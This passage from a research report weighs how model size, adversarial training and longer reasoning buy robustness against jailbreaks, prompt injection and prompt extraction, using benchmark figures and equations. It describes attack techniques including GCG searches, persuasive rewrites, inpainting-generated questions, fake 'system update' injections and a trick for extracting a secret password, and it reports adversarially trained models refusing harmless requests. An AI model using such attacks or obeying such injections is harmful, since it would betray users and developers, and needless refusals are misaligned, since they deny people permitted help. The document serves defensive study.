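The competition's organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had broken the weaker models rarely worked on the stronger ones. An attacker may therefore have to search for attacks on the robust model itself, which takes more compute if that model is also larger.

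Newer models have narrowed the gap on some tests. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that the ASR within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark was 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5. Most of Haiku's weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where the ASR was 24.4%, compared with 0.2% in coding. Against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on earlier Claude models, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded on Haiku 5.5, about the same as for Anthropic's most advanced models. Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 83.2% on the same 15-attempt test, so moving from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 lowered the ASR by 76.1 percentage points, while moving from Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5 would lower it by 6.1.

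### Why these tables cannot isolate size

The first obstacle is that outsiders don't know how large the models are. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. The tiers may differ in all of these. Even the improvement from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 could be partly due to size, since two models called Haiku may have different parameter counts.

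Release dates matter too, because developers keep improving their training against prompt injection. Between Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. This drop is about as large as the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. So when a developer releases its tiers a few months apart, the order of release can make either tier look more robust.

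The attacks can also favour particular models. In the coding test, Gray Swan optimised its attacker on earlier models and then used it on the new ones. A new model might do well because it resists attacks in general, or because its weaknesses differ from those of the earlier models. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards but reached its competitors' models through public services that may include them, which complicates comparisons between developers.

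At very low rates, chance and small changes to a test also matter. For Opus 5 in computer use, Anthropic reported an attack success rate per attempt of 0.54% in July and 0.18% in its later summary for Fable 5.1, although it describes both tests as 14 scenarios with 200 attempts per scenario. The two results differ by about ten successes in 2,800 attempts, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed by about eight on the July test.

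Pythia avoids most of these problems, but its largest model is small and weak by current standards, and the main experiments tested classifiers rather than chatbots or agents. To isolate the effect of size in modern models, a developer would have to train several sizes on the same data, give them the same safety training and run new attacks on each one. Among public results, the StrongREJECT test on Qwen2.5 comes closest to this.

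### The cost on each query

Increasing a model's size, on its own, mainly increases the compute needed to search for attacks. The Qwen2.5 classifiers show why this is inefficient for a developer who wants only robustness. If the number of rounds needed for an attack stays the same, attacking a model with 14 billion parameters takes 28 times as much compute as attacking one with 0.5 billion, but running the larger model also takes 28 times as much, for honest users as well as attackers.

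For a query with a 600-token prompt and a 400-token answer, the smaller model uses about 1 TFLOP and the larger one about 28. Ten rounds of GCG on a 100-token input, with 128 candidates per round, take about 130 TFLOP on the smaller model and 3,700 on the larger. Using the larger model therefore adds about 3,500 TFLOP to the compute an attack needs, but the developer spends that much extra compute after about 130 queries. If one query in 1,000 were an attack of this kind, the developer would use nearly eight times as much extra compute as the attackers. An attacker with a reusable jailbreak would not need to run the search.

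Prices are a rough guide to the same trade-off in commercial models, since they also reflect profit margins and efficiency. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 4.5 cost three times as much, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts entry-level Claude Haiku 4.5 hybrid reasoning model* (2025). At the success rates in Gray Swan's competition, an attacker would need about 77 attempts per success against Haiku and 100 against Sonnet, so a customer would pay three times as much for a model that takes about 30% more attempts to break.

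A more expensive model is sometimes less robust. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5. Yet Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, on three of the four tests in the table.

Most developers train larger models for their abilities, not for robustness. If they would deploy the larger model anyway, any robustness that comes with it requires no extra compute. But those abilities also make the model a more attractive target, as Howe and colleagues point out, so it may face more attacks and do more harm when one succeeds.

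## What does adversarial training buy for the compute it uses?

Adversarial training can greatly reduce a model's attack success rate (ASR) for a tiny fraction of the compute used in pre-training. The protection is strongest against attacks like those in the training data. In every case Howe and colleagues measured, doubling the adversarial training compute less than doubled the compute an attacker needed.

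### The training loop and its gains

Howe and colleagues started from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers described above. In each round they added 200 newly attacked examples to their pool and chose at most 800 of that round's 1,000 training examples from it. Once the pool held more than 800 examples, they favoured recent ones and those on which the model had the highest loss.

Once a model has learned to resist short attacks, the GCG search finds few new failures, so the researchers lengthened it from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training. They also trained small models for more rounds, up to 60 compared with 5 for the largest Pythia, to make total compute more similar across model sizes.

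On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

On the Spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pre-training compute per email succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pre-training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, the attack takes about $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs per email and the training about $2 \times 10^{17}$, so the training used only about as much compute as attacking ten emails.

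Generating new attacks against the current model in every round takes more compute than generating them all at the start, but it makes the model much more robust. *MixAT* (2025) tested both options in a training method for chat models. When the attacks adapted to Llama3-8B during training, at least one of the test attacks succeeded on 25% of harmful requests. This rose to 52.5% when all the training attacks were generated against the original model.

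### Why larger models need fewer examples but more compute

Every round uses the same number of examples, so training a model with $N$ parameters for $r$ rounds takes compute roughly proportional to $N \times r$. A larger model saves compute only if the number of rounds it needs falls by a larger factor than its size grows.

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models reached a given attack success rate in fewer rounds of adversarial training but used more FLOPs to get there. The largest Pythia model is 1,500 times the size of the smallest, so even if 5 rounds did as much for it as 60 did for the smallest, it would still use more than 100 times as much compute.

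Larger models needed fewer examples partly because some of them started out more robust. Within each family, robustness improved at similar rates at all sizes, so larger models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it. This makes it less certain that the larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted GCG better because they had learned more from the same safety training.

### Which attacks the protection covers

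Howe and colleagues also tested their models on attacks that they had left out of training. Training with GCG searches of up to 64 steps protected models of every size against 128-step searches and the weaker BEAST attack. Larger models gained no special advantage.

Training on a weak attack helped much less against a strong one. After training on random strings, GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large models improved even less. The researchers suspect that small models learned a simple rule for spotting odd strings and that large models already did not need it, but they did not test this.

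Protection also depended on where the attack string appeared. In training, it always came at the end of the prompt. When the researchers inserted it 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty mattered too. The smallest Qwen2.5 model handled the new position on Spam but not on the harder Harmless task.

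When the attack string came at the start of the prompt, no model of any size was reliably protected. This result comes from a single run because the attack takes a lot of compute, as changing the start of a prompt forces the model to recompute everything after it.

For classifiers, the gap may matter less than it seems. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended Pythia model on film reviews with ten-token GCG strings. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with the string at the end, 58% near the end and 26% at the start. The classifier takes its answer from the last token, so they expected text far from it to have less influence. But someone who hides a prompt injection in a web page often cannot choose where it lands in the model's input, so an agent needs protection at every position.

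### The offense-defense slope

Howe and colleagues also compared how fast the two sides' compute has to grow. For each amount of adversarial training, they estimated how much compute GCG needed per input to reach an ASR of 2%. On logarithmic scales, the results for each model size lie roughly along a line, which corresponds to a power law:

$$C_{\text{attack}} = k\,C_{\text{adv}}^{\,s} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log C_{\text{attack}} = \log k + s\log C_{\text{adv}}.$$

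$C_{\text{adv}}$ is the compute used for adversarial training, $C_{\text{attack}}$ is the compute the attacker needs, and $k$ is a constant for a given model, task and attack. The exponent $s$ is the offense-defense slope. If the developer doubles $C_{\text{adv}}$, the attacker needs

$$k\,(2C_{\text{adv}})^s = 2^s\,C_{\text{attack}}.$$

If the defender and the attacker both double their compute, the ASR stays the same when $s$ is 1. When $s$ is below 1, the attacker has $2^{1-s}$ times the compute needed to keep the ASR constant, so the ASR rises. All the slopes that Howe and colleagues measured were below 1, and they were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

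If $s$ is 0.5, doubling the training compute raises the attacker's requirement by only 41%. The developer needs four times as much training compute to double that requirement, and 100 times as much to raise it tenfold.

If the odds of success rise in proportion to attack compute (a slope $a$ of 1 in the attack curve from the previous section), the ASR rises only from 2% to 2.8% when both sides double their compute. When both use 1,000 times as much, it rises to 39%.

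Attackers can use more extra compute overall than the developer even when the slope is below 1, because the developer trains once, while an attacker who runs a new search for every input uses compute each time. If training takes 100 times as much compute as one attack, doubling the training compute adds 100 units for the developer and 0.41 units to each attack, where one unit is the compute for one attack before the doubling. After about 240 attacks, the attackers' total extra compute exceeds the developer's.

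The training loop may partly explain the low slopes. To find failures in a more robust model, the developer has to run longer attacks on 200 inputs at a time, so the compute for each round rises with the compute an attacker needs. If the developer also needs more rounds, their total compute grows faster than the attacker's.

Howe and colleagues evaluated each model on 500 attacked examples, so the 2% threshold is about ten examples. The slopes therefore describe how training protects the inputs that are easiest to attack, and the slope for a typical input could be different.

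### Could larger models reverse the advantage?

The slope was below 1 at every model size, but the lines for larger Pythia models were shifted towards higher attack compute and lower training compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, a large enough model could take more compute to attack than to defend.

A simple calculation shows what this would require. Let an attack take $i$ steps after $r$ rounds of training. The compute for each step and each round is roughly proportional to the model's size $N$, so

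$$\frac{C_{\text{attack}}}{C_{\text{adv}}} \propto \frac{N \times i}{N \times r} = \frac{i}{r}.$$

Model size $N$ cancels when comparing attack compute with adversarial training compute, because a larger model increases the compute for each attack step and each training round by the same factor. Scaling up therefore helps the defender relative to the attacker only if attacks on larger models need more steps after the same number of training rounds.

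The evidence for this is mixed. Larger Pythia models still needed more steps after adversarial training, but the difference between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes was smaller. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on Pythia and on simple classification tasks.

$C_{\text{adv}}$ also leaves out the compute used to build the larger model. For the largest Pythia model, pre-training took 100,000 times as much compute as the adversarial training that cut the ASR on Spam from 50% to under 10%. A developer who would not otherwise build the larger model has to count all of the pre-training compute.

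Earlier work on images is a further reason for caution. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, developed the first scaling laws for adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, using a ten-step PGD attack that made each training iteration nine times as expensive. For images of a given quality, they modelled the loss as

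$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ is the number of images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains.

They used the formula to divide compute better between network size and data. They matched the previous best robustness with 20% fewer training FLOPs, and their best network correctly classified 74% of attacked images, compared with 71% before. But the formula also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. Their best network used just over $10^{21}$, about a billionth of that.

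People also scored only about 90%, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. The ceiling was therefore partly due to a flaw in the test, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for text. More generally, robustness can improve steadily over several orders of magnitude of compute and still eventually level off.

### Searching for attacks inside the model

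A developer can also get more robustness per unit of compute by using less compute to search for attacks. GCG needs a lot of compute because it has to choose among whole tokens. In large models, nearly all of that compute goes to trying 128 candidates in each step, so when Ehghaghi and colleagues varied their estimate of the compute used for the gradient, the total changed by only about 1%.

The search is easier inside the model, which converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then turns these numbers into new ones, called activations. These numbers can change by small amounts, unlike tokens, so the developer can use PGD, as with the pixels of an image. One PGD step takes a forward pass and a backward pass to the perturbed numbers, or about $4N$ FLOPs per token. A GCG step takes about $262N$ by Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula, or 65 times as much.

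In continuous adversarial training, the developer perturbs the embeddings. Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, reported that this was orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for text. It also made models with 2 to 7 billion parameters more robust to real text attacks, including GCG and PAIR. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a later layer instead, a method that *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. He and colleagues write its objective as

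$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y) + \lambda \max_{\tilde H \in \mathcal{B}(H_l(x),\varepsilon)} \ell(f_\theta(x;\tilde H),y)\right].$$

$H_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$ for input $x$, and $\tilde H$ is a perturbed version within a distance $\varepsilon$ of them. The first loss, $\ell$, keeps the model accurate on clean inputs. The second trains it to give the correct answer $y$ even with the worst perturbation PGD can find, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

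On the film review task, He and colleagues compared this method with Howe and colleagues' loop. The table gives the compute per 512-token training example and the ASR of a ten-step GCG attack. Without a defence, the ASR was 97% to 99%.

| Model | TFLOP per example, GCG search | TFLOP per example, latent search | ASR after GCG search | ASR after latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750 | 167 | 58% | 2% |
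| Qwen2.5-3B | 331 | 66 | 35% | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 162 | 29 | 19% | 14% |

Ordinary training on one such example takes about 23 TFLOP for the Llama model. Latent adversarial training therefore uses about 7 times as much compute, and the GCG loop about 160 times as much. The comparison somewhat favours the latent method, because He and colleagues chose its best settings from several trials, while the Llama model had only five rounds of the GCG loop and might have improved with more.

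The ranking reversed on other tasks. With Pythia-1.4B on the password task, GCG succeeded 4% of the time after the GCG loop but 88% after latent training, close to the 92% with no defence. The success rates on Spam were 11% and 29% respectively. The password prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token string changes them far more than it changes a film review. He and colleagues suggest that training on small perturbations of the activations doesn't prepare a model well for such a large change.

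Where the search that uses less compute works, it raises $k$ in the power law. If latent training gave the same robustness for 1/22 of the compute, as the Llama figures suggest, and $s$ were 0.5, the attacker would need 4.7 times as much compute for a given amount of training compute. Howe and colleagues think that latent methods might also improve the slope. The main tests by He and colleagues use only one strength of GCG, so they cannot show whether the slope improves.

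Further cuts in compute have reduced robustness more. He and colleagues searched for perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, and trained only a small added module. This used about 30% fewer FLOPs per step on average, but the ASR on Llama rose from 2% to 15%. This is a poor trade unless the developer lacks the compute for the full method, because the compute is saved only once and the model stays weaker the whole time it is in service. On Pythia-1.4B, removing half of the neurons raised the ASR to 89%.

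### Cheap training and unfamiliar attacks

Chat models face a wider range of attacks than these classifiers, and the training that uses the least compute often fails to protect against some of them. *MixAT* combines the two kinds of search by first rewriting a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbing the embeddings of the result. The table compares versions of Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven methods, including simply asking, worked. The last column is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

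| Training | Cost | GCG | Persuasive rewrites | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG search | $192 | 0% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Continuous search | $20 | 12.5% | 25% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Persuasive rewrites | $9 | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewrites and continuous search | $11 | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| The same, with some GCG | $80 | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

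The choice of training data mattered more than the amount of compute used for training. The most expensive training stopped GCG completely but left the model open to persuasive rewrites, and it made the model refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. The combined method was far more robust and cost about a seventeenth as much. Adding GCG examples to it cost about $70 more and protected only three more of the 40 requests, while the model refused more harmless ones.

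A new attack can still undo much of this progress. *MixAT* found that its attacks broke Llama3-8B on 15% of requests after the combined training with GCG. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version with different requests and a different grader, and found that attacks broke it on 77% of requests. Almost all of the increase came from an attack called inpainting, while GCG still succeeded only 4% of the time.

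Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer, and the diffusion model writes a question that might naturally come before it. These questions read like ordinary language and often work on many models. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests against Llama3-8B after continuous adversarial training and 94% after latent adversarial training.

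To counter this, Hu and colleagues trained models on such questions. They generated 1,000 for each harmful request, kept the 16 that worked best and perturbed their embeddings during training. The share of requests that at least one attack could break fell to 36% for Llama3-8B and 18% for Qwen2.5-14B. More variety in the questions helped, as raising the number per request from 1 to 16 reduced the ASR of inpainting on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. However, the strongest attack in the test came from the same method that had produced the training data. The results show that developers can train against inpainting once they know about it, but provide little evidence of how well the models would resist a new attack.

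Developers can also get more from the attacks they already have. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gave more weight to examples on which the model did badly. They replaced the average loss with

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{L/\tau}\right],$$

plus a term that sets $\tau$ during training. Each example's influence is then proportional to $e^{L/\tau}$. With a $\tau$ of 1, an example with a loss of 3 gets 88% of the weight and one with a loss of 1 gets 12%. A large $\tau$ brings back the ordinary average.

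This takes almost no extra compute, because the search for attacks stays the same. Adding it to one continuous method cut the average ASR across four kinds of attack from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr-7B and from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B. But one version that reduced the average ASR on Llama-3-8B to zero also made the model fail 35% of a set of simple harmless questions.

For prompt injection, training against attacks found inside the model has been less successful. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of this continuous training on Llama-3.1-8B, with attack success rates from 2.2% to 7.0%. The rate was 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks, which needs no search during training. *SecPO* therefore uses text attacks that adapt to the model as it learns. After about 30 training steps, the search rarely found an injection that worked. Either the model had become robust or the search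 had become too weak to find its remaining failures, and only testing with a stronger attack could show which.

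## What does longer reasoning buy, and on which tasks?

Longer reasoning, unlike adversarial training, needs no examples of attacks, so it might also work against attacks nobody has foreseen. In experiments, it has worked well when a clear rule determines what the model should do, but much less well when the rule is vague or the attacker alters an image's pixels.

### Reasoning against attack strength

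Zaremba and colleagues published the main evidence in January 2025, from experiments on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested, and in the text experiments they gave the models no information about the attacks. They only requested more reasoning, as OpenAI does to get better answers in mathematics. Adversarial training can make a model refuse harmless requests, whereas extra reasoning tends to improve ordinary work, so a developer may want it regardless of any gain in robustness.

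For most tasks, the researchers varied both the model's reasoning compute and the attacker's resources. Their charts plot reasoning compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and the attacker's resources on the vertical axis, with colour showing the attack success rate (ASR). Depending on the attack, the attacker's resources are measured as the number of tokens in a many-shot prompt, of attempts by a model that rewrites its attacks, or of copies of an injection on a web page. Each row therefore shows the effect of more reasoning against a fixed attack, and each column shows the effect of a stronger attack against fixed reasoning.

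### Tasks with a clear rule

Many experiments used the arithmetic test in which the model must ignore all text between two tags. The problems were sums and products of two-digit numbers and harder questions from MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven.

Longer many-shot prompts succeeded more often. But at every prompt length, the ASR tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

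When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, the ASR rose before it fell as reasoning increased. If the right answer is 9, the model has to work that out before it can give the attacker 63, and with very little reasoning it couldn't do so. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model needs some minimum of compute to do what the attacker wants. A low ASR at low effort can therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than resistance, and a developer who compared only two low settings might conclude that reasoning makes a model less robust.

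The attacks that were revised after each failure were more inventive. One was a fake system update stating that an error had set all answers to 42. Another redefined "ignore" to mean "actively override". A third claimed that a bug was dividing the model's answers by seven and told the model to multiply them to compensate. Adversarial training might need examples of each trick, but a model can reject all three by applying the rule about the tags. These attacks also succeeded less often when the model reasoned for longer.

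The size of that effect is uncertain, however, because the horizontal axis for these attacks shows the model's total compute over a run of up to 25 attempts. A model that resists more attempts writes more replies and so uses more compute. Some of the apparent link between compute and robustness could therefore come from longer runs rather than longer reasoning.

Arithmetic is an artificial task, so the researchers also tested rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. They chose rules that leave little doubt about what counts as a violation. Many-shot prompts and rewritten attacks succeeded less often with more reasoning.

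The third task is closer to an agent's work. The model received a factual question that is hard to answer from memory and a web page containing the answer. The attacker had added instructions to the page to write "COMPROMISED" instead. With enough reasoning, the ASR fell to zero in most settings. In a longer version, the model received several web results, with the injection in the last one. The ASR again approached zero once reasoning passed a certain level, and raising the number of injections from 1 to 256 made little difference.

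These injections were obvious, though. The attacker asked for a word unrelated to the question and changed nothing else on the page. An instruction tailored to the user's task would be harder to spot. The near-zero rates are therefore good evidence that reasoning helps a model ignore obvious injections, but weaker evidence that it helps against adaptive ones.

### Requests the policy does not clearly forbid

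The results for harmful requests depended on the attack. Zaremba and colleagues first took 60 requests from StrongREJECT that violated OpenAI's policies and combined each with 35 known jailbreaks from social media and research papers. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of replies, which is three or four out of 35. This approximates an attacker who knows in advance which jailbreaks work best. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with longer reasoning.

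The gain disappeared when the attacker could choose the wording. The program that rewrote harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually tried early on to remove any sign of bad intent. In one published example, it turned a request for ways to hide suicide plans from crisis services into a request for an educational comparison of online privacy tools.

OpenAI's policy may well allow an answer to the second request. But the automatic grader compared the reply with the original request and counted any relevant information as a successful attack. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to a mismatch between the grader and the policy, not to a failure of robustness. More reasoning cannot make a model refuse a request that its policy allows it to answer.

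Similarly, many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests but up to 25% on past-tense versions, and longer reasoning didn't seem to help. When the researchers read the replies, they found many cases ambiguous, like the question about how people had plagiarised in previous years.

This explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring, because an attacker can use the information whether the model broke its policy or the policy had a gap. If it is right, a developer who paid for longer reasoning would gain little on such requests until someone wrote a more precise policy.

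### Human attackers

People can judge violations better than an automatic grader and invent attacks that a program might miss. Forty red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get o1-preview to produce erotic or extremist content, or to help with self-harm or illegal acts. They attacked the model at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level it was using, and collected 20 successful prompts at each. Zaremba and colleagues then tried every prompt at the other four levels.

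| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, so their chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% to 4%. The ratio is uncertain because each average is based on only 20 successes. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be about 1.1 to 3.8. The middle three levels are too close to rank.

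The success rate of transferred prompts fell from 36% at the lowest reasoning level to 19% at the highest, with most of the improvement coming by the third level. The design probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prompts tested at the lowest level had already beaten longer reasoning, while those tested at the highest had beaten only shorter reasoning. Attacks that beat more robust models tend to transfer better, as they did in Gray Swan's competition with Claude models.

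Extra reasoning helped even less in an earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people to make agents break their deployment rules. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning did almost nothing for o3-mini. The organisers call their evidence inconclusive and suggest that extra compute makes a model more robust only if the model uses it to deal with its own weaknesses.

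### Adversarial images

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images. One of their datasets, Attack-Bard, consists of 200 photographs with small pixel changes optimised to fool other models. The attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong label.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts the attack success rate at 46% initially and 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. Zaremba and colleagues describe this as a consistent improvement, and McDonald and colleagues as a plateau well above zero. Both descriptions fit the data, since the extra reasoning corrected about 14 of the 200 labels and left about 78 wrong.

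This small gain may reflect better accuracy in general rather than resistance to attack, because the score counts any wrong label, including mistakes the model would make on the original photograph, and reasoning also improved accuracy on unaltered photographs. The image tests even included prompts that told the model to be careful, which the text tests did not. McDonald and colleagues attribute the plateau to low base robustness, which is the model's robustness before it uses extra inference compute.

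### Four conditions for safe behaviour

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to behave safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, to tell data from instructions and to rank instructions from different sources.
2. A specification exists that says what the model should allow and how it should resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows this specification, either from the prompt or from training.
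4. It can apply the specification to the case in front of it, even when the input is unlike anything in its training.

They claim to have shown a benefit only for the fourth. The arithmetic test met the other three in advance, because tags marked the attacker's text, the rule about them was unambiguous, and the prompt included it. The model only had to apply the rule to some strange text, which a model can do step by step by finding the tags, setting aside what is between them and solving the remaining problem.

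The other conditions depend on information that a model can't get by reasoning. The experiment let the attacker write anything between the tags except the closing tag. An attacker who could forge that tag could add text that looked like part of the user's question, and the model couldn't tell who had written it, however long it reasoned. A model also can't work out a private policy that it has never seen. Longer reasoning may help a model apply its specification correctly, but it doesn't fix a badly written specification. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the specification to the law.

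Knowing a rule and applying it are harder to separate in practice, because a model may know a rule from training and still fail to recall it. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) tested one jailbreak on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to recall its safety rules and reason about them. With one attempt per request, the ASR was 91% when the model used about 55 reasoning tokens, 7% with 484 and 0.2% with 3,843. On another open model, Qwen 3.6 35B, turning reasoning on raised the ASR from 44% to 95%. Hoang and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's training. If they are right, reasoning helps a model resist harmful requests when training has given it rules to recall. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

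A model may also have to search for the evidence it needs to apply a clear rule. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated online shops and asked agents to buy the one product that best met the user's stated wishes. The shops promoted other products through sponsored listings, search rankings and hidden costs. This diverts the agent from the user's task, though it is not strictly an attack because the shops work as designed. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.6 Sol's share of correct purchases from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then stayed at about that level at high effort.

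The gain disappeared in a shop with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort made the right purchase 90% of the time when the shop did not steer it, but never in 50 tries when it did. Li and colleagues found that in all 50 failures the model looked at only the first page and bought a product that met the minimum requirements but was not the best available. The model had plenty of compute for reasoning but used it to compare the products the shop had put first.

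### The same pattern in open models

OpenAI did not disclose the size of its o1 models or exactly how it varied their reasoning. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models came from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families, and two of them had extra safety training. The researchers used budget forcing to set the reasoning length at 100 to 16,000 tokens.

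The researchers used one test for each of three threats:

- For prompt injection, they hid an unrelated question in a text the model had to work on. In one example, the model had to explain a law on corporate fraud, and the text about the law ended with a request to say what books are made of. The prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in the text.
- For prompt extraction, an attacker tried to make the model reveal a secret in its own instructions. In one case, the model played a bank's security robot with a password, and the attacker asked it to convert its instructions into Python code. The prompt ranked the system's instructions above the user's and told the model to keep secrets.
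- For harmful requests, the researchers sent 450 requests from 45 categories, such as malware and personal insults. They added no rule to the prompt and relied on each model's training to make it refuse.

The table gives the robustness of the example models, meaning the share of cases in which the model ignored the question, kept the secret or refused the request.

| Test | Rule in the prompt | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
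|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Prompt extraction | Yes | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Harmful requests | No | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

Most of the other models followed the same pattern. These figures count only the final answer, so they miss any forbidden material in the reasoning, which an attacker might be able to read.

The replication makes it much less likely that the original result depended on something specific to OpenAI's models. It also extends the result to prompt extraction, which Zaremba and colleagues had not tested. But the attacks were mild. The injected questions were harmless and undisguised, and none of the attacks adapted to the model. Even so, QwQ-32B followed about a quarter of the injections after 16,000 tokens of reasoning, whereas the attack success rate for the o1 models came close to zero on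 many of their tests. The tasks and the models both differ, so it is unclear which explains the gap.

Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning didn't help with harmful requests because such requests are often ambiguous. This agrees with the earlier explanation for the misuse prompts, but their test cannot confirm it. The first two tests had both a clear case and a written rule, while the third had neither, so the missing rule could also be the reason. Adding a written rule to the third test's prompts would help separate the two explanations.

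The third test also doesn't test jailbreaks, since its requests are undisguised. A model that refuses 70% of them at every budget may apply a fixed standard for which requests are acceptable. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that o1 models resisted known jailbreaks better when they reasoned for longer.

### Robustness per unit of compute

None of the results for the o1 models show how much robustness a developer gets per FLOP. Zaremba and colleagues publish no FLOP figures, and the human red-teaming results give compute only as levels from 1 to 5. More reasoning helped, but we can't calculate how much compute it took without the models' sizes and the number of tokens.

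The budgets in the study by Wu and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Because budget forcing controls the length of the reasoning, the budget should be close to the number of tokens the model actually used. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters. By the formula $2NT$, going from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens takes an extra

$$2 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times 15{,}900 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOPs},$$

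or about 1,000 TFLOP per query. For that, the ASR of prompt injection with one attempt fell by 40 percentage points, from 65% to 25%. The average price is therefore about 25 TFLOP per query for each percentage point. For prompt extraction, where the ASR fell from 40% to 20%, it is about 50 TFLOP.

These averages probably hide steeply diminishing returns. One simple assumption is that the odds of a successful attack fall as a power of the number of reasoning tokens $R$:

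$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,R^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the ASR, $c$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ measures how much the defender gains from more reasoning. For prompt injection, the odds fell from 1.86 to 0.33 while the budget grew 160-fold, so

$$\gamma = \frac{\log(1.86/0.33)}{\log 160} \approx 0.34.$$

Each doubling of the reasoning budget would then cut the odds of success by about 21%. For prompt extraction, $\gamma$ is about 0.19, so each doubling would cut the odds by about 12%.

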